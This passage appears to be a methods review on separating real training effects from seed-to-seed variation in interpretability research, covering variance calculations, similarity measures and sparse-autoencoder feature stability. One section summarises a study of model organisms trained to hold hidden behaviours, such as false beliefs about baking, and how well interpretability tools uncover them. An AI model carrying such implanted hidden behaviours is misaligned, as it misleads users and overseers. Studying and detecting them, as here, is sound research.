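Suppose that runs of one condition have averages with variance σ²_run, and that examples within a run have variance σ²_ex. The measured average of n examples from one run then has variance σ²_run + σ²_ex/n. Averaging k independent runs divides this by k, and taking the difference between two conditions doubles it, so the standard error of the difference is

√(2(σ²_run/k + σ²_ex/(kn)))

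If the variance between runs and the variance between examples are both 1, comparing one run per condition on 10,000 examples gives a difference with a standard error of √(2 × 1.0001), or about 1.41. A researcher who treated the examples as the only source of random variation would calculate √(2/10,000), or about 0.014, which is a hundred times too small. With that estimate, two runs of the same recipe would appear to differ significantly at the 5% level about 98% of the time.

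Spreading the same 10,000 examples over more runs helps a great deal:

| Runs per condition | Examples per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.14 |

With only one run per condition, we can't estimate the variance between runs, σ²_run, so no calculation on those two models can correct for it. If the true effect is as large as the standard deviation between runs, a study needs about 16 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

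Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness when they resample only the test items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds a term to its intervals for variation between training runs. Some training conditions had several seeds and others had one, so the researchers pooled the variance from the first group and applied it to the second. This assumes that all the conditions vary equally from run to run, but it is better than assuming that the conditions with one seed don't vary.

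Hierarchical resampling can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of representations learned from long-term records of people and households, reports a difference of 0.0037. When the researchers averaged over seeds before resampling, the 95% interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. With hierarchical resampling it was −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect. They also warn that five seeds can't give p < 0.05 under their test, even if all five favour the same condition. The same is true of a two-sided sign test, where five agreements out of five give p = 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

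When much of the variation comes from evaluation, replaying each trained agent more often can reduce it with less compute than training more agents. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of small agent on a grid-world task, with 30 seeds each, and replayed every saved agent three more times to separate the effect of the seed from the difficulty of each map and luck in the replays. About ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. But for a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance came from luck in the evaluation, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred seeds.

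Differences in map difficulty cancelled out because every agent faced the same maps. Showing every model the same inputs helps in a similar way when comparing activations, although some inputs may still suit one condition better than another. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found a case where the choice of inputs added more uncertainty than the seeds did. It compared image networks with human brain scans, using five seeds per learning rule. In an early visual area, an untrained network matched the brain better than one trained by backpropagation, the standard method. The difference was 0.031, and the standard deviation between seeds in the early areas was at most 0.006. In a later area, the seeds again varied little, but the choice of images added enough uncertainty to leave the comparison unresolved, and settling it would have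 required more images.

### Pooled plots that cluster by run

PCA on activations pooled from several runs counts differences between runs as ordinary variance. Suppose two runs contribute equally, their averages are 40 within-class standard deviations (σ) apart, and the averages for true and false statements are 4σ apart within each run. Two equal groups whose averages are d apart add d²/4 to the variance along the line between them, so the runs add 400σ², the classes add 4σ², and PC1 will separate the runs. With three runs, the averages lie in a plane, so differences between runs can take up both dimensions of the plot. The plot would then show three clusters, each with true and false statements mixed together.

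If the two runs came from different conditions, the same plot would show a cleanly separated cloud for each condition, even if the conditions had no effect.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) contains a real example, using weights instead of activations. The researchers trained 350 models on one dataset and 560 on another, with the data divided into time windows, and ran PCA on the models' final-layer weights. The points clustered by seed because the hidden units were in a different order for each seed. After the researchers matched the units across models, the points clustered by time window, showing an effect of the training data that the differences between seeds had hidden.

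Fitting PCA to each run separately avoids this problem. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) trained autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) on handwritten digits, using a different random seed for each. The plots looked the same when each network had its own PCA, but differed when the PCA fitted to one network was applied to the others.

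Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same axes, so pooling them is more reasonable. Subtracting each run's average before pooling removes the run effects. This is suitable for comparing classes but not conditions, because each run belongs to one condition and the subtraction also removes any overall effect of that condition.

A lineup for a pooled plot also has to shuffle condition labels between whole runs. Shuffling them between individual points would mix the labels within each run's cluster, making the real plot easy to pick out from the shuffled ones. This method needs more than one run per condition, because otherwise shuffling only swaps the conditions' labels and leaves the grouping unchanged.

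*The world seems different in a social context* (2022) plots the activations of ten networks on two principal components but tests its claim separately. It uses a mixed model to test whether the activations vary more under one experimental condition than another. The model includes a random effect for each network, so that repeated measurements from one network don't count as measurements from different networks.

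### Fine-tuning compared with its own reruns

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations and how far apart reruns of the same fine-tuning lie. Their main model was Qwen3 1.7B, which they trained to call software functions in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They used 900 examples and 29 training steps.
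- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They used 398 pairs and stopped after 12, 29 or 60 steps.
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward for correct answers and 100 to 300 steps.

For SFT and DPO they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. GRPO changed all the weights.

To compare two models, they ran both on the same 500 pieces of general text and passed the activations through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. They paired each feature at layer 14 with each feature at layer 22 and measured how strongly the two were active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, which they call edges. The distance between two models is the fraction of edges in either list that appear in only one of them.

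Two SFT runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the original model was 0.057 to 0.061 from the SFT runs. This means fine-tuning replaced about 290 to 320 of the 10,000 edges, and a second run with another seed had about 175 to 195 edges that the first did not. The distance between reruns was more than half the apparent effect of training.

Chen and colleagues call the range of distances between reruns a band. They count the fine-tuned models that are further from the original than any two reruns are from each other.

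| Model and training | Between reruns | From the original | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, SFT | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
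| Qwen3 1.7B, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

In both models, the effect of SFT is clearly larger than the variation between reruns. Training all of Qwen's weights instead of the LoRA matrices gave a larger margin. The reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, and the original was at least 0.308 away from them. The result also holds for straight-line distances between activations at layer 22, which are closer to what PCA uses.

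DPO is at the edge of its band. Training for five times as many steps barely increased its distance from the original, and the number of models outside the band showed no consistent trend as steps increased. At 29 steps, between zero and three of the four models were outside the band, depending on which of five distance measures the researchers used.

The GRPO models were no further from the original than from one another, yet GRPO had changed the model's behaviour, raising the share of function-calling tasks it solved from 53% to about 89%. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. Their GRPO runs also differ in number of steps, and one used a different reward, which probably widens the GRPO band and makes a change harder to detect.

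Run-to-run variation can hide a real change. Suppose training moves every run by the same vector of length s, plus a random vector of length e that differs between runs, with all these vectors at right angles. Each run is then √(s² + e²) from the original, and two runs are √2 × e apart. The first distance is larger only if s is greater than e, so comparing the two distances would miss a shared change smaller than the random one. This is only an illustration, because the distances between edge lists are not straight-line distances. With straight-line distances, averaging the runs before comparing them with the original would help, because the random parts would partly cancel.

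### How much a few reruns can establish

The SFT model that the researchers examined first was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but that standard deviation comes from only six distances among four models. Chen and colleagues prove that four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2 on this test, however large the effect.

The null hypothesis is that the original model behaves like one more rerun. With k reruns there are then k + 1 interchangeable models. Call a model the odd one out if its distance from every other model is greater than every distance among the others. Two models, A and B, can't both be the odd one out. For any third model G, the distance from A to G would have to be greater than the distance from B to G, and also smaller. At most one of the k + 1 models has this property, and each is equally likely to be that one, so the probability that it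 is the original is at most

p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With four reruns, the p-value therefore can't be lower than 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. If the researcher tests only one of the k reruns against the original, the lowest possible p-value is 1/k. Neither limit depends on the number of distances between models, which grows much faster than the number of models. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. All 20 were further from the original than any two of them were from each other (190 pairs), which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048.

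The null hypothesis isn't quite realistic, since every run starts from the original model. In the geometric illustration, if training added only random changes, the original would be closer to each run than the runs are to one another, so the test would be conservative. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this holds for their edge distances.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the original (0.0571 to 0.0615) than all four DPO runs (0.0317 to 0.0356). Eight runs can be split into a first and second group of four in 70 ways, and only two of these put one group entirely above the other. If the recipe made no difference, all 70 would be equally likely, so p = 2/70, or about 0.029. With three runs per recipe, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so an equal design needs at least four per recipe to reach 0.05. The researchers calculated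 this p-value after seeing the result. The recipes also differed in their data, dropout and learning rate, which was ten times higher for SFT, so the comparison doesn't show that the training objective caused the gap.

### Other sources of variation, and a test of mechanism

Changing the type of GPU can matter as much as changing the seed. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the edge lists of the same trained models on another type of GPU, the lists differed from the originals by 0.030 to 0.037, about the distance between two reruns. Their first DPO results mixed GPU types, and the number of models outside the band rose from zero to two to four as training progressed. When they used only one type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim that the effect grew with training. In a separate check, two DPO runs with the same seed, code and hardware matched for five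 steps and then diverged.

The variation between runs also depended on the inputs. Between GRPO runs, it was about 25 times as large on function-calling prompts as on general text, and even SFT no longer stood out from it. A comparison on those prompts could have missed an effect several times the size of the one the researchers had found on general text. They tested the full procedure on only one small model with one SFT recipe, so the amount of variation may be different in other models.

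A change in activations also doesn't prove that the model computes its answers differently. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced the values of layer-14 features that appeared only in the SFT model's edges with values from another prompt. With 10,000 edges, this changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as replacing comparable random features did, but only 3.5 times as much by the median.

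But if SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, their importance relative to features found only in the original model's edges should have increased after training. It fell slightly with 5,000 and 10,000 edges. With 2,000 edges, the original model's features did no better than random ones, so the comparison was invalid. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that SFT changed the activations, not that it changed the mechanism.

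### When data order makes little difference

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found much less variation between runs. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so they can test whether interpretability methods uncover it. The team gave each small language model one of three behaviours, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted them to produce the behaviour about equally often.

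The team then scored how easily several methods could uncover the behaviour from the activations. One method, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the behaviour about 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but about 11% of the time for models in which the team had worked the behaviour into the original preference training.

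Szablewski and colleagues repeated each training method for the cake-baking models with two more data orders. The scores barely changed for almost all the methods, and even for the exceptions, they varied far less between data orders than between methods.

These results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues less than they seem to. The Lottery compares one training method with another. When Chen and colleagues did the same, the gap between SFT and DPO was five times the spread within either method. Their less certain results came from comparing a model with a lightly trained version of itself, where the effect was smaller.

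The studies also used different measures. A score for guessing a hidden behaviour can stay the same when many details of the activations change, but those changes affect the edge distance. The Lottery changed only the data order, while the SFT reruns also had new initial values for the LoRA matrices. This second difference probably explains less, because data order also affects the edge distance. When Chen and colleagues gave each DPO run its own data order, the standard deviation of the distances rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019.

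The cake-baking behaviour was also hard to uncover with any method. Scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary, so the Lottery's reruns may understate how much scores would change for the other two behaviours, which the team didn't have the resources to rerun.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suggest why the training method had such a large effect. They re-examined 19 of the Lottery's models with the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make most likely. The behaviour was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Some training methods damaged the models' general abilities more than others, and changing the data order presumably affects that damage much less than changing the method does. The correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the low scores.

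### Accuracy after fine-tuning

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and measured benchmark accuracy rather than activations. They spent weeks comparing training datasets before they retrained one configuration with new seeds, which set the data order and the initial values of the LoRA matrices. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference between datasets that they had been interpreting was smaller than that range, and they abandoned five conclusions.

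They describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error from using a limited set of questions. That ratio is very uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. That run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

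By their calculation, detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. One effect was still statistically significant. Models trained without a second set of examples, which had no written reasoning, scored 6.9 points higher (p = 0.0008). That difference is smaller than the range across the three seeds, but the estimate came from 15 separately trained models instead of two.

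The same three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos agreed closely on other measures. All three reasoned in Greek, which the original model did in none of 1,000 answers. Their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long, compared with about 1,010 for the original model. Three runs are enough to show that the seed was not responsible for effects this large.

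## Methods for finding structure that recurs across runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos could compare their runs directly because accuracy and word counts mean the same thing in every model. A given activation coordinate can mean different things in different models, so researchers either compare quantities that don't depend on the axes, such as distances between the activations for different inputs, or align the axes first.

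### Similarities between inputs

Mehrer and colleagues took the first approach when they correlated RDMs, and their results depended on which measure of distance they used.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, uses dot products instead:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks. Write the activations as tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and subtract each column's average.
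2. Within each network, compute the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two n-by-n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
3. Treat these two tables as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them.

The result simplifies to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. It lies between 0 and 1, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either network's activations doesn't change it. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures of its kind.

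Kornblith and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten small image classifiers trained from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. With CKA, they found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best of the older measures based on canonical correlation. In transformers, all the measures did better than chance, so the older ones don't always fail this badly.

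The weakness of CKA is easiest to see when we write it in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the eigenvalues of the two networks, and let uᵢ and wⱼ list the inputs' positions along the corresponding components, scaled to length 1. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²)

CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. If one component has a thirtieth of another's variance in both networks, it counts for about a thousandth as much, so CKA favours large components even more strongly than a variance share does. Massive activations make this worse. If PC1 has 97% of the variance in two runs and the tokens have the same relative positions along it, CKA is at least 0.999, even if everything else in the two networks is unrelated.

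CKA can also be high by chance when there are few inputs. If the activations for 100 inputs were pure noise with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated networks would have a CKA of about 0.98, because nearly every pair of activation vectors would be close to perpendicular in both networks. To detect this, one can shuffle the rows of one network's activation table and recompute CKA. If the score stays high, it doesn't depend on the two networks representing the same inputs similarly.

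With enough inputs, the greater weight CKA gives to large components is itself informative. Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers with different initial weights were similar mainly along their largest components. In the penultimate layer, they shared about ten dimensions, which is also the number of image categories. This fits Mehrer and colleagues' finding that networks' representations matched closely for category averages and much less for individual images. Kornblith and colleagues' PCA plots of an intermediate layer from two such classifiers also look alike. A plot dominated by the categories that the networks learned to distinguish may therefore be fairly stable across seeds.

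### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the same two tables and finds one direction in each network so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The output is usually the average of the correlations or of their squares.

Reversibly stretching or skewing the activations doesn't change the correlations that canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds. A linear probe without regularisation can undo the same changes, so CCA suits a researcher who cares about what a probe could find. CCA gives a class difference with 1% of the variance as much weight as PC1, but it gives the same weight to directions that contain only noise, which rarely match between runs.

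CCA also needs far more inputs than dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by this stretching of the activations gives the same score to every layer with at least as many dimensions as inputs, if the layer's activations are linearly independent. A study of 400 statements therefore could not use CCA to compare such layers with 4,096 dimensions.

Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of noise. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) runs PCA on each network first, then applies CCA to the components that explain most of the variance. This brings back the problem of large components hiding smaller ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, where PC1 alone had 99.9% of the variance, a 99% cutoff would keep only that component. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations.

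### Procrustes alignment

The second approach is to rotate one network's activations onto the other's. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation R, possibly including a reflection, that minimises ‖Y − XR‖². There is an exact solution. The singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is a diagonal table of non-negative numbers. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ, and the remaining squared distance is

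‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the entries of Σ)

If we first scale both tables to a total size of 1, this distance lies between 0 and 2, and we can use the sum of the entries of Σ as a similarity score between 0 and 1.

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, so it can fit chance patterns. For the same 100 noise inputs as before, the best rotation gives a similarity of about 0.99. Researchers should therefore fit the rotation on some inputs and measure the similarity on others. For noise, the similarity on those other inputs would fall to about zero.

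The rotation can also be used to test a single class, such as truth. A researcher can fit the rotation on ordinary text, use it to map the truth probe from run 1 into run 2, and score the probe there on labelled statements. A high score shows that both runs encode truth along corresponding directions. A low score is harder to interpret, because high-variance directions mostly determine the rotation, so it may misalign a class direction that has less variance.

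Procrustes alignment, like CKA, ignores which individual units carry the information. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) offers a measure that takes this into account by matching units instead of rotating the whole space.

### Overall agreement and one class

The four invented inputs show that an overall score can reveal little about one class. Suppose a second run gives the same activations as the first, but without the third coordinate. A and B are true and C and D are false, so this was the only coordinate that separated the true inputs from the false ones.

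| Measure | Similarity of the two runs |
|---|---|
| Correlation of RDMs (straight-line distance) | 0.95 |
| CKA | 0.96 |
| CCA | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.91 |

A linear probe is always right in the first run and useless in the second. CCA still gives the two runs a perfect similarity score, because it averages over only as many dimensions as the smaller representation has, and both dimensions of the second run have an exact counterpart in the first.

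*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that the CKA between two networks is the average agreement between simple linear decoders trained on each network for the same random labels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Agreement is measured by comparing the two decoders' outputs over all the inputs. CCA is the same average for decoders with a different penalty on their weights. Nearly all random labels are meaningless, so the label that a researcher cares about makes almost no difference to the average.

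For two classes of equal size, the decoder that corresponds to CKA uses the difference between the class means. In the example, the decoders agree perfectly for "A and D against B and C" but not at all for "A and B against C and D", because the second run's class means coincide for that split. Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixing one label in advance may be useful for testing a specific hypothesis. They also show that Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA, because a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders agree on average, but decoders can agree on average even when the distance is large.

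### Tests of the measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether these measures respond to changes that matter and ignore the rest. They began with pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, rating the two models' layer 7s as more similar to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance rated the two layer 7s as more similar only when the comparison was with layers at least four or five away.

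In the second test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the result was farther from the original layer than the last layers of two models trained from different seeds were from each other. As they deleted components, they measured how accurately a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions (chance is 50%). They then compared distances with differences in accuracy across larger collections of models.

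| | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components deleted before the change exceeded the seed difference | about 85% | 97% | about 55% |
| Probe accuracy by then | 70% | 63% | 75% |
| Rank correlation with accuracy differences: layers and seeds | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| The same: deleted components and seeds | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The same: fine-tuning seeds only | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

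CKA showed a change larger than the difference between seeds only when about 23 of 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA covers more than the two components in a PCA plot, but it can also miss structure that accounts for little variance. Two runs could therefore have a high CKA even if only one of them encodes such a class.

Procrustes distance was always close to the best measure in these comparisons, so it is a reasonable default. In harder tests, where models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, no measure had a rank correlation above 0.25 with the differences in accuracy.

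### Matching sparse autoencoder features

At a finer level, researchers can check which individual features recur. A sparse autoencoder assigns each feature a direction in activation space, called its decoder vector, so researchers can compare two autoencoders by computing the cosines between their decoder vectors. Unrelated directions have cosines close to zero, and most studies count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match.

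The simplest rule pairs each feature from one run with the nearest feature from another, but it can pair two features with the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose features a and b from the first run have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 with feature c from the second, and 0.8 and 0.1 with feature d. The simple rule pairs both a and b with c. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a with d and b with c, for a total of 1.65, because the other one-to-one pairing totals only 1.0. In practice, the two rules give almost the same results.

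In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the algorithm to autoencoders trained on the same activations in the same order, but with different initial weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both its decoder vector and its encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, matched. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Among nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

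Many of the unmatched features still had accurate explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred more often had higher scores.

The language model stayed fixed in these experiments, so the differences come from the autoencoders. PCA would have given the same components each time. With two separately trained language models, differences between the models would add to those between the autoencoders, and cosine similarities between decoder vectors would be meaningless until a researcher aligned the models' activation spaces. One alternative is to correlate the features' activations on the same tokens, as McCann did.

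### Why the most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan found that the features a language model depends on most are harder to find again than typical features. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained from another seed. Of 50 features chosen at random, about 27 would have had no match.

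They traced this to PC1, which massive activations make enormous. An autoencoder can rebuild PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several tilted features whose sideways parts cancel. Suppose an activation is 100 units along PC1. One seed might learn two features at 60 degrees to PC1, tilted in opposite directions:

- feature 1 = 0.5 × PC1 + 0.87 × u
- feature 2 = 0.5 × PC1 − 0.87 × u

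Here u is any direction perpendicular to PC1. When both features are active at 100, their u parts cancel and they sum to exactly 100 units of PC1. A second seed might do just as well with a direction u′ that is perpendicular to both PC1 and u. But each of its features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each of the first seed's, so none would match.

The example also shows why these features seem so important. Setting feature 1 to zero halves the reconstruction of PC1 and leaves 87 units of u uncancelled. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the sideways part of each top feature. This caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole feature, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact.

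The training objective matters because most of these autoencoders limit how many features can be active but not how strongly they activate. The pair above needs a total activity of 200, while a single aligned feature needs 100. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activity to autoencoders trained on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction stayed as good.

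The other remedy was to subtract PC1 before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary remained at 44–68%, so PC1 explains why the top of the ranking was so unstable, but not why roughly half of all features fail to recur.

The ranking of features depends on how researchers measure importance. Setting a feature to zero produces activations that don't normally occur in the model. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another typical value of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match without any correction for PC1. In Pythia 1.4B, only 27.5% did, so this method doesn't always solve the problem.

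### Different features, same subspace

Two autoencoders can describe the same part of activation space without sharing any features. Suppose one learns features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets are perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is 0.67, so none count as matches.

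In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that this accounts for much of the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable with ten billion tokens.

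The unstable features tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often. This is consistent with Delisle and Tan, who also found a weak positive relation between importance and reproducibility over the whole dictionary. The relation reversed only at the top of the ranking.

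Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for the first run's own. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size contains 60% of an average direction's squared length. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run provides better evidence. It did about equally well in other runs, so the unstable features do tend to occupy a particular region.

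Delisle and Tan compared subspaces between seeds for the features most aligned with PC1, and measured the agreement against chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.68 in GPT-2, where chance would give 0.59, and 0.36 in Qwen2.5 7B, where chance would give 0.04. The Qwen result is stronger evidence of shared structure because it is further above chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to test whether the proposed mechanism is sufficient to cause instability. The data had 80 features in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace can make features unstable, though they acknowledge it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

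### Geometry and dynamics

Whether two networks agree can depend on what a researcher compares. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step, on each of three tasks. They varied the architecture (four types), the activation function (two types) and other settings to get 96 configurations, and trained each with 30 seeds.

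In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, of each of three inputs. Projected onto the first three principal components, the states of every architecture moved between the corners of a rough cube, with one corner for each of the eight possible memories. SVCCA still revealed systematic differences, and the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

The researchers then looked for fixed points, states that the network's update leaves unchanged. Eight stable fixed points stored the memories, and unstable ones between them directed the state from one memory to another. When the researchers drew each network as a graph of its fixed points and the transitions between them, the graphs were very similar across architectures. They had excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10% of the total), which makes the agreement look slightly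 better than it was. In another task, adding up a signal over time, the fixed points differed somewhat by activation function.

These comparisons are mainly between architectures, so they don't measure the effect of the seed, but they show that networks can solve a task in the same way and still differ in geometry. Geometric similarity can also be high when networks don't share a solution. In the adding task, SVCCA similarity was higher between trained and untrained ReLU networks than between trained networks with different activation functions, even though the untrained networks couldn't do the task.

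### Structure specific to one run

Searching only for structure that recurs across runs can miss features that matter. People use one particular model, and a feature that appears in no other run may still affect what that model does.

Ding and colleagues examined 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary test data, but on a harder test with different kinds of examples, their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The further a model's activations were from those of the most accurate model, the more their accuracy on the harder test tended to differ, even though the researchers computed the distances on ordinary data. So at least some of the differences between seeds that look like noise in a similarity measure reflect real differences in behaviour.

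If a probe finds a class in one model and an intervention shows that the model uses it, the finding is still true of that model even if a rerun lacks the class. But that finding can't support a claim about the training recipe. A feature can also fail to recur when the model hasn't changed. If it disappears when a researcher retrains only the autoencoder, the feature is one of several possible descriptions of the same model.

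Structure can recur across runs without being meaningful. The PCA plot of every random walk shows an arch, and a difference in length between true and false statements will show up in every model that reads them. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, though automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

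### A protocol for several runs

Suppose a researcher has trained ten models with the same recipe and wants to know whether the recipe produces models that encode the truth of statements.

1. Set aside three runs for exploration. In these, the researcher can look at PCA plots, try different layers and token positions, and adjust the probe. They then write down one hypothesis, such as "At layer 14, on the final full stop, a linear probe has a higher AUROC than a classifier that sees only the text."
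2. In each of the other seven runs, train a new probe on the training statements and score it on held-out ones. Each run has its own probe, so there is no need to align the runs.
3. Subtract the text classifier's AUROC. This leaves one number per run.
4. Report all seven numbers, with their mean and spread, and calculate the uncertainty from the runs instead of the statements.

Suppose the seven differences are 0.12, 0.09, 0.15, 0.11, 0.02, 0.13 and 0.08. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.042. The standard error is 0.042/√7 = 0.016, and with seven runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.45 standard errors either way, from 0.06 to 0.14. All seven differences are positive, so a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2⁷, or about 0.016.

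That interval describes the average over many runs of the recipe. The range for a single new run is wider, because it includes the spread between runs:

0.10 ± 2.45 × 0.042 × √(1 + 1/7)

This ranges from −0.01 to 0.21. On average, the recipe produces models that encode truth better than the text baseline, but the next model might show no advantage.

All seven runs use the same held-out statements, so neither range reflects variation from the choice of statements. If the runs began from one pretrained model, the result applies only to fine-tuning that model again. Computing CKA between every pair of runs would give 21 numbers, but they wouldn't be independent, because pairs share runs. The same is true of the pairs of reruns that Chen and colleagues compared.

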